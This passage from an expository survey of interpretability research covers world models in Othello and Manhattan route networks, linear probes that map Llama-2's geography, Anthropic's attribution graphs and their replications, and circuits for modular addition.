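A world model may also be *local*, meaning that it works only for some inputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that Othello-GPT has a world model but also relies on brittle heuristics, so the world model explains only part of its behaviour. On this definition, the evidence for local rules doesn't count against a world model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that language models similarly combine sophisticated mechanisms with simple heuristics.

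The definition leaves out some abilities that people may associate with a world model. AI researcher Andrew Ng took the Othello experiments as evidence that language models understand the world to some extent. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, replies that using a map well doesn't show an ability to make a new one. The edits show that Othello-GPT uses its board to predict moves, but not that the trained network could work out the board of an unfamiliar game from a few examples.

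Other researchers define world models by behaviour. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) defines a world model as a set of possible states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. It tests for one by observing how a network adapts to new tasks. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do not rely on behaviour because a program could predict the next board in noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to call such a program a model of the game.

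Behavioural tests can still expose failures that a probe would miss. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should predict the same legal moves after each of them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a network trained on random Othello games passed such tests, while one trained on championship games did not. Cao and colleagues report that the championship network could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones.

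Random play reaches many positions that experts would avoid, which may force a network to learn the rules more thoroughly. But the random games in Li and colleagues' data also outnumbered the championship games by more than 100 to 1. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a network on a set of random games as small as the championship set and giving it the same tests.

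## Maps of the world and of Manhattan

Besides Othello-GPT's game board, researchers have drawn maps of real places from neural networks. One group drew a recognizable world map from Meta's language model Llama-2 and took it as evidence that the model had learned geography. Another group got a tangle when they drew a map from a network trained on routes through Manhattan, and they concluded that the network was far from having learned the streets. Later experiments have complicated both conclusions.

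A map can show what a probe can decode from a network's activations, what the network uses, or what its output implies. The Llama-2 map shows what a probe can decode, and the tangled map of Manhattan shows what the network's routes imply, but neither shows what the network uses.

### Painting the world with a probe

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places. They ran each name through Llama-2, stored the activations at its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict the place's latitude and longitude:

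$$\hat W = \arg\min_W\; \lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

Each row of $A$ holds the activations for one place, and the same row of $Y$ holds that place's coordinates. The second term keeps the probe's weights small, which limits memorisation. To draw the map, they applied the probe to places that weren't in its training data, plotted the predicted coordinates and coloured the points by continent.

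On these new places, the probe accounted for most of the variation in the coordinates, with an $R^2$ of 0.881 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.911 for the largest. A more flexible probe raised this by 0.02 at most. The probe did much worse on places within New York City, where the $R^2$ for the largest model was only 0.359.

The shape of the continents might come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose Llama-2 had a separate direction for each country and no information about where the countries are. The probe could still learn from its training data to compute

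$$\text{latitude} = 46\cdot\text{France} + 0\cdot\text{Kenya} + 36\cdot\text{Japan} + \dots$$

where each country's name stands for 1 if the place is there and 0 otherwise. Every French town would land in the middle of France, and from a distance the map would look right.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection and tested it by leaving out one country at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe was trained on no places from the country being tested. Random guessing gives 0.5. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, since directions for regions larger than a country could produce the same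 result. When they left out whole boroughs of New York City, the error was 0.433, not much better than chance.

They also found single neurons whose activations tracked the coordinates of places, and ablated some of them in the smallest model. For one neuron, the ten Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most were all about climate. For another, the next word was "Europe" in five of the ten. After "Mount Etna, one of the tallest active volcanoes in", ablation made "Europe" about seven times less likely.

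The ablations are causal evidence that the model uses these neurons in some text about places. But predicting a climate zone or the word "Europe" requires only the broad region, so they don't show that the model uses coordinates. A more direct test would be to move a city's activations along the probe's longitude direction and check whether the model's answers about the city's time zone and neighbours change to match.

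The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted the results but rejected the conclusion, because "correlations aren't causal, semantic models".

### How much of the map comes from word associations

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the experiment with fixed word embeddings instead of a language model. These embeddings summarise which words tend to appear near each word. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each place name and trained the same kind of probe on the averages. The $R^2$ was between 0.50 and 0.59, depending on the embeddings.

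The words that appear near a place name contain many small clues to the place's location. The vectors for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" were more similar to the vectors for eastern places, while those for "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities, were more similar to the vectors for western places. A probe can estimate longitude by adding up hundreds of these clues, even though no single word gives the longitude.

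An average of word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a vector for every Wikipedia article as well as for every word. On the places that have such a vector, the results were:

| Source of the vectors | $R^2$, latitude | $R^2$, longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
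| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector for the article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2, smallest model | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

By $R^2$, the article vectors close about 70% of the gap between GloVe and Llama-2, but by median error they close less than 40%. The two measures differ because $R^2$ uses squared errors, so it depends mostly on the largest errors. A high $R^2$ is therefore poor evidence of a detailed map. If we put every place at the average location of its country, each country becomes a single dot, but $R^2$ is still about 0.96, higher than Llama-2's.

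The comparison also favours the article vectors in two ways. Each vector is already linked to the right place, whereas Llama-2 must infer the place from its name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which also supplied the place names.

Llama-2 is still more precise with the control. It also orders places within a country better than the article vectors do, although not well (correlations of 0.36 and 0.25 for latitude). In another test, Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that could be predicted from the country alone and trained a new probe on the rest. Its predictions of latitude within countries correlated at 0.55 with the true values. Also removing what GloVe could predict lowered the correlation only to 0.46. Llama-2 therefore contains some local geography that simple word associations don't explain.

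None of the probes could locate a continent that was missing from their training data. When the Americas were left out, the typical error in longitude with Llama-2 was more than 150 degrees. Leaving out the Americas is a severe test because few places elsewhere share their longitudes, but the result shows how much the probe depends on training examples from each continent.

However, word associations can themselves contain a rough map if nearby places tend to appear together in text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* traces the readable latitudes and longitudes to regularities in how often words occur together. The geometry is also robust. For calendar months, it persisted even after the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months together.

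Barenholtz's control shows that a probe can draw a recognisable world map without a language model. It doesn't address causal evidence, such as the neuron ablations. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack a model of the world, and the control hasn't been run on the larger Llama-2 models.

### A street map rebuilt from a network's routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each route gives an origin, a destination and a list of moves, each in one of eight compass directions. One transformer learned from the shortest paths between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides, another from shortest paths with simulated traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks.

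More than 99% of the random-walk network's top predictions were legal turns, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection with 99% accuracy. Li and colleagues had used similar tests on Othello-GPT, but Vafa and colleagues argue that such tests can miss serious faults. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random, without using any information about the board, would make a legal move in over 99% of positions.

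Their own tests cover more of the route ahead. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any legal continuation of one is also legal for the other. In the *compression* test, they sampled continuations of one route and checked whether the network also assigned them a reasonably high probability after the other. The random-walk network passed only half the time.

To picture what the network's output implied, they had it generate 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and fitted these to the real intersections of Manhattan:

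1. The algorithm follows each route from its origin and draws the real street for every legal move.
2. At an illegal move, it draws a false street in the stated direction. The street may end at any intersection within half a mile, and the algorithm chooses the one that lets the route continue for longest.
3. No intersection may have more than one outgoing street in any direction or more than four in total. If a route breaks these limits or ends in the wrong place, the algorithm gives up on it.

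The procedure draws a false street only when no street on the real map fits, which limits the number of false streets. The result was still a tangle of them, some of which would need flyovers to cross the others, and the algorithm failed on 1,987 of the routes. For comparison, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes and added random errors to the same share of them, 20%. The map rebuilt from these routes looked much more like Manhattan.

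This control rules out a network that represents the streets and the taxi's position correctly but occasionally outputs the wrong direction. A network could still represent the streets correctly but get the taxi's position wrong. In the corrupted routes, the moves after an error still fit the taxi's true position, so the algorithm can account for the error by drawing one false street. If a network mixes up two intersections, its next moves may fit the wrong one, and the algorithm may have to draw several false streets.

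Vafa and colleagues also tested the networks with detours. When they replaced 75% of the random-walk network's moves with random legal ones, 74% of its routes were still valid. When they instead used the legal moves that the network gave the lowest probability, 51% were valid. The shortest-path network was far more fragile. It had found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs, but replacing 10% of its moves with unlikely ones cut its valid routes from 99% to 6%.

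### Looking inside the same network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network. For each intersection $v$, they averaged the activations from many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections:

$$u_v = c_v - \bar c$$

They then identified the taxi's position on new routes by finding the nearest of the averages $c_v$. For 99.6% of intersections, this was right at least 90% of the time.

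The researchers also tested whether the network encodes the streets between intersections. They added the direction for one intersection to the activations, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. Out of 4,516 candidates, the correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%. A separate probe, tested on intersections left out of its training, predicted the next intersection correctly 89.2% of the time.

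In their picture of the first of these tests, Beckmann and colleagues drew every Manhattan street in its real position and used colour to show how highly the correct intersection ranked. Only the colours come from the network, so the picture would look like Manhattan whatever the result.

To test whether the network uses these directions, they "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections, $X$ and $T$, each one move from the destination but requiring different moves. With the taxi at $X$, they edited the activations at one layer:

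$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would have been right from $T$. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of trials when the edit used random intersections. In a larger test, teleportation worked at least once for 99.3% of the testable intersections, and in more than half the trials for 94.0% of them.

They also found a *goal compass*, a plane in activation space where the angle gives the direction of the destination. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi's course over the next 12 moves was typically within about 18 degrees of it. When they removed the compass, the network reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away 23% of the time, down from 94%, but more than 99% of its moves were still legal. Removing a random plane made no difference. Finding a legal turn and heading for the destination therefore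 depend on different information in the activations.

Beckmann and colleagues could also predict each intersection's latitude and longitude from its direction, with an $R^2$ of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network of the same design. The resulting map is similar to the Llama-2 map, and they note that they haven't shown that the network uses this layout.

### Why the routes go wrong

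The network encodes the streets well but still makes illegal moves. Beckmann and colleagues attribute these to superposition, in which the directions for thousands of intersections overlap in a small part of the activation space. Normally the true position has the strongest signal. When that signal weakens and other activity increases, a wrong intersection can have the strongest signal instead, and the network may make a move that is legal there but not at the true position.

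Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. The harmful ones are most common when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is at least 20 moves from its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of positions on routes like those in training and 5.4% of positions in the researchers' version of the reconstruction test, but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves. The test used random pairs of intersections, which were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training.

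A network can also fail the compression test even though it recognises that two routes lead to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct shared intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the pass rate fell from 98% to 17%. The network made its mistakes on the long journey after the shared intersection.

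Interventions partly support this explanation. Adding the direction for the true intersection after every move raised the share of routes without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with unlikely detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so more than a quarter of those routes still failed. Either the edit doesn't fully restore the position, or something else also causes failures.

The defence applies to the random-walk network and not to the others. With the same methods, Beckmann and colleagues found a much weaker map in the shortest-path network:

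| Kind of evidence | Measurement | Random walks | Shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 99.6% | 12.7% |
| Decoding | Next intersection named correctly by a probe | 89.2% | 23.5% |
| Use | Intersections where teleportation usually works | 94.0% | 14.9% |
| Behaviour | Routes without an illegal move | 91.5% | 71.7% |
| Behaviour | Success with unlikely detours | 63.1% | 0.0% |

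Part of the difference in decoding comes from the method. In a separate test on the shortest-path network, a trained probe decoded the position correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averages. But the probe's directions worked less well for teleportation, at 20.5% compared with 35.5% for the averages.

If "world model" means the network's internal representation of the streets, Vafa and colleagues were wrong about the random-walk network. But they defined the term by the sequences a network can generate, and the network fails by that definition. An accurate map in the network's activations doesn't help a passenger if the network can't handle a detour. Nor does it help a scientist who hopes to learn an unknown map from a network's output, which is one of the uses Vafa and colleagues had in mind. Beckmann and colleagues could extract the internal map only because they already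 knew which intersection the taxi had reached at every step.

Behaviour can also vary between networks whose internal maps are about equally good. A smaller random-walk network, trained for longer by other researchers, scored about the same as the large one on decoding and slightly lower on teleportation. But it completed 77.5% of the detour routes and confused intersections about a third as often as the large one.

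### Why prediction can produce coordinates

The random-walk network learned a much better map than the shortest-path network, which suggests that map quality depends heavily on the training data. Vafa and colleagues note that each pair of origin and destination has only one shortest path, which may limit what a network learns from such routes. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines simpler walks and shows in detail how learning to predict the next move can produce coordinates.

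Its walkers move on a square grid and must reach a fixed endpoint after exactly 20 steps. The one-dimensional version shows what a good predictor needs. If the endpoint is $d$ squares to the right and $\tau$ steps remain, the probability that the next step goes right is

$$P(\text{right}) = \tfrac12\left(1+\frac{d}{\tau}\right)$$

With $d=2$ and $\tau=4$, the walker must take three steps right and one left, so the probability that the next step goes right is 75%. The order of the earlier steps doesn't matter. Position and remaining time form a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that nothing else about the past helps predict the future.

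Small transformers trained on these walks made nearly the best possible predictions, and their first attention layer computed a version of this statistic. It gave almost equal weight to every earlier move, so its output contained their average:

$$\frac{(x_t,\,y_t)}{t} = \frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Delta_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the displacement at step $i$. The moves right, right, up and left give (0.25, 0.25) in any order. An attention diagram of this layer would look dull, with equally thick lines to all the earlier moves, but the network computes its position by this even averaging. The two averaged coordinates and the logarithm of the time accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations after this layer.

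Transformers trained with different endpoints or obstacles had very similar coordinates after attention. Their later layers, which turned the coordinates into predictions for each version of the task, differed more. The coordinates also separated squares with identical next-step probabilities but different later possibilities.

Recurrent networks predicted the walks equally well, and probes could also read the position from their activations. But the coordinates were mixed with other information instead of dominating a separate stage. Both kinds of network have to track the walker's position, but the architecture affects how clearly a picture of the activations shows it. The study didn't test walks unlike those in training, so it is unclear whether the more clearly separated coordinates would hold up in the unfamiliar conditions that made the taxi network fail.

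## Interactive circuit graphs of a language model

Researchers found the game board and the street map using known positions, but nobody has such labels for most of what a language model does. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that doesn't need them. For a single prompt, it draws an *attribution graph* of the steps that led the model to its next token. Researchers explore the graph in a browser, then test what they see by changing the model's activations.

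*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, mostly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was selling at the time.

### Building the graph

Since single neurons are often polysemantic, Ameisen and colleagues train a more readable replacement for the model's MLPs, called a *cross-layer transcoder*. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out:

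$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted output of its MLP. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers.

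The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 22%. The error was about half as large for the 18-layer model. Even in that model, when tested without easy tokens, replacing the MLPs with the largest transcoder preserved the top prediction only 50% of the time.

To study one prompt, the researchers add back the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder misses, as a constant that appears in the graph as an *error node*. They also fix the attention weights at the values the original model computed. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence that the two work in the same way, because the outputs would match however bad the transcoder was.

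With its weights fixed, an attention head only multiplies vectors by constants and adds them up. The direct effect of a feature $s$ on the input of a later feature $t$ is therefore linear:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Each edge in the graph is the effect of one feature on another, $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of the first feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.2 from a Texas feature, 1.2 from a feature for naming a capital and 0.3 from a Dallas feature, a total of 2.7. If its threshold is 2, removing the Texas feature leaves 1.5 and switches the Austin feature off, although the Texas feature supplied only 44% of the input.

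Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It makes all edges positive, scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and adds up the strength of every path:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If the "Austin" feature supplies half of the input to the output and the Texas feature directly supplies another 0.2, the Texas feature has a total influence of $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.44 = 0.42$. By default, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the influence on the output. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared several thresholds:

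| Influence kept | Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from visible features and tokens instead of errors or pruned nodes. A graph small enough to read comfortably leaves out a lot.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

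In the browser, the active features appear as nodes above the tokens of the prompt, with the output at the top. Clicking a node opens the feature's dashboard and lists its strongest edges. A researcher can start from "Austin", follow the edges backwards and pin the features that seem important. They can then group pinned features with similar roles into a *supernode* and name it. One of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in the state, but only its connection with Texas matters here, so Lindsey and colleagues grouped it with the other Texas features.

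The simplified graph has one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". It also has a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". This suggests that the model uses both the two-step route and a shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model answered with words that weren't capitals.

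In the most convincing test, researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and found a group of California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that weren't US states sometimes required a stronger edit.

These results are good evidence for the two-step route. They are less informative about the shortcut, because suppressing "Dallas" interferes with both routes at once. The swap shows that the shortcut can't keep the answer at "Austin" under a strong edit, but it doesn't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes.

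### How much the interventions test

Part of this agreement is almost automatic. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a direct edge already measures how one feature's output feeds another feature's input. Their experiments also keep the attention weights fixed, so the direct effect of suppressing "Dallas" on "Texas" is nearly certain to match the graph. The later effects on "say Austin" and on the answer are a more meaningful test. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, and they chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

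Setting features to zero often changed the answer too little, so the researchers usually set them to a negative multiple of their normal value. A feature's activation is never negative in ordinary use, so these experiments show more clearly what a group of features can do than how much it usually does. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect.

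They ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, or an angle of 37 degrees), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains in a graph need more checking than short ones.

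### A rhyme chosen in advance

The graphs can also lead researchers to hypotheses they didn't start with. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the second line and look for a rhyme at the end.

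Suppressing the "rabbit" features there led the model to write a different line that ended in "habit". Steering towards "green" changed the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break, not at other tokens. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the new line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. (One of the lines they print among the successes ends in "hare", so the count may include near misses.)

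The "rabbit" feature made the model write "rabbit" several tokens later, after a line that led up to it, which is much better evidence of planning than if the word had come immediately. It is unclear how common such planning is. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks the right features.

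### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did.

Attention causes many of the failures. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that information from the first "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, because the method fixes the attention weights without explaining them. Induction heads produce this pattern, and a traditional attention diagram may be more helpful here. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the option marked B but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right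 year.

Error nodes can also hide the important steps. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude refused it, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs omit inactive features by default, even though the model may have given an answer because something switched a feature off.

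Other losses come from the researchers' choices. They grouped features by hand, a process they call somewhat subjective, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. Their simplified diagrams leave out features they considered boring, such as those that indicate that a prompt is about mathematics, and they deliberately didn't measure how much of the answer these diagrams explain. For the case studies, Lindsey and colleagues also marked some nodes of interest so that an extra round of pruning would keep them.

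The choice of transcoder also changes the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but it hides a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph represents it less faithfully.

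Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture after one or two hours, with experiments taking additional time. They found the raw graphs of little use without a good interface, and they consider it one of their most important contributions. They also warn against relying on the method for safety audits, because failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that none exists.

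### Public tools and replications

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version in May. Participants in the company's fellowship programme built the library, *circuit-tracer*, and Decode Research added the graphs to Neuronpedia, the website that also hosts feature dashboards. Visitors could generate, label and share graphs for small open models such as Gemma 2 2B without writing code. In August, Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) announced that visitors could also intervene on features in the graph interface.

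By then, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the site, according to a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model than Claude, also activated Texas features as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, and its graph contained shortcuts too. In Llama 3.2 1B, Hanna and Mueller found features that track where clauses end. Changing these features altered how the model continued fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may or may not begin a new clause.

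Goodfire's replication, which examined how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11, gave less tidy results. Some features responded only to years ending in numbers close to 11 and promoted larger numbers, which makes sense, but another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Goodfire's explanation of the behaviour differed somewhat from an earlier one, probably because sparse transcoders tend to learn features that respond to a narrow range of inputs.

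The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues compares the graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin on one prompt, but not how it stores facts about capitals in general. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem with 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during". They found no feature that was active on all 12, so graphs of the same behaviour may share few features even if the mechanism is the same.

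### Explaining where the model attends

Two developments in 2026 address the lack of attention in earlier graphs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes new Neuronpedia graphs of Qwen3-1.7B, based on work by the research group OpenMOSS. These graphs also replace the attention layers with sparse features, drawn as triangles. Selecting a triangle lists the pairs of features that contributed most to the model attending from one position to another. The announcement includes a new version of the Dallas graph.

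Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do without a replacement model. A head's attention score for two positions $d$ and $s$, before softmax, depends on a single matrix, which they split into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$:

$$\text{score}_{ds} = \sum_k (x_d\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_s)$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the strength of pair $k$. The algorithm takes what every earlier component wrote along each of these directions and removes the most important contributions one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions, called *signals*, become the edges of the graph, and the algorithm then traces the components that sent them.

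Franco and colleagues tested this on sentences that mention two people, where the model has to name the one who receives something. For Gemma 2 2B, the graphs averaged 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. The graphs also fell into distinct groups. GPT-2 used different signals depending on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M was more sensitive to small changes in wording. An explanation of how a model does this task on one sentence may therefore fail on a nearly identical one.

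Users can inspect the graphs in a dashboard, which shows a description of each signal written by a language model. A signal counted as interpretable if a second language model accepted its description significantly more often for texts where the signal was strong than for random texts. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The test is fairly lenient, and more than two thirds of the descriptions for Gemma failed it, so a user who reads them as established labels will often be wrong.

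### When a language model reads the graph

A person who spends one or two hours on each graph would need at least 1,000 hours to read 1,000 of them. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give a language model the descriptions of a graph's features and ask it to sort the features into supernodes. By automated measures, these groups were as interpretable as those made by people. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals like the one about Dallas, the model produced a group for the intermediate step. They also had it annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text, then used a language model to pick out those that seemed worth a person's time.

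An automated annotator is faster than a person, and researchers can run it repeatedly on one graph to measure how much the grouping varies, which a person can't do because they remember their earlier reading. Researchers can also withhold the results of interventions from the annotator, so that its groups are predictions made without seeing those results.

The 97 successes are weaker evidence than they appear. The annotator is a language model that can already connect "Dallas" and "Austin" through Texas without evidence from the graph, so it could form a "Texas" group from a few features that hardly affect the answer. A useful control would be to add unimportant Texas features to a graph that lacks the intermediate step and count how often the annotator still reports the step.

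Mistakes in the descriptions also cause mistakes in the groups. Ameisen and colleagues generally found labels written by people more reliable than automatic ones, but people also made errors. The researchers concluded from example texts that one feature responded to sums ending in 5, but a plot of its activations on all two-digit additions showed that it responded to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. A person who doubts a description can open the examples and follow the edges, but an annotator that receives only descriptions cannot notice such an error.

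*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) relies less on a language model's judgment. A language model writes additional prompts, and fixed rules group the features by their responses to these prompts. To test a group, the method swaps its features between prompts and compares the effect with that of swapping the same number of random features spread over the same layers. This comparison shows whether the group matters more than a random set would, and researchers could apply it equally well to groups made by people.

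It is harder to check which graphs a language model passes over. Lindsey and colleagues discovered the planned rhyme because they noticed features where they hadn't expected any. A language model that selects graphs by what seems interesting may discard such a case as noise without anyone knowing. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by reading a random sample of the graphs the model rejected.

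## Circles in networks that add, and controls for visual findings

An attribution graph covers only part of what a language model does on one prompt. But in a network that only adds small numbers, researchers can trace nearly the whole computation and compare it with what they infer from a picture.

The sums are *modular*, meaning that counting starts again from 0 after a fixed number. Clocks add modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In 2022, Ziming Liu and colleagues plotted the embeddings of small networks trained on such sums. In networks that could solve sums outside their training data, the numbers lay in circles. This suggested that the networks add by rotation, like the hand of a clock, but a circle might just be a convenient way to store the numbers.

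### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

In their account, the embedding places each number $a$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. Here $w = 2\pi k/113$, and the whole number $k$ is the circle's *frequency*. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network has only the coordinates of the two points, but it can compute those of the sum from them:

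$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb$$

For example, 100 + 30 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, each step of 1 turns 44.6 degrees, so, leaving out full turns, 100 lies at 140.2 degrees and 30 at 258.1 degrees. Their coordinates are (−0.768, 0.640) and (−0.207, −0.978). The formulas give (0.786, 0.619), the point at 38.2 degrees, where 17 lies.

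The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, here 17. One circle isn't enough, because 25 lies only 3.2 degrees from 17 at this frequency and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up the scores. If all five had equal weight, 17 would score 5 and 25 would score only 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues started with a *Fourier transform*, which splits a series of values into waves, rather than with a picture of a circle. They applied it to the embeddings and found that only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial strength. The later parts of the network used 5 of these. The output depends on the MLP's activations along ten directions, two for each of the 5 frequencies. Along these directions, the cosines and sines predicted by the formulas accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

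They also ablated the frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the output scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. These tests could easily have failed, and together they make a strong case that the network relies on these waves.

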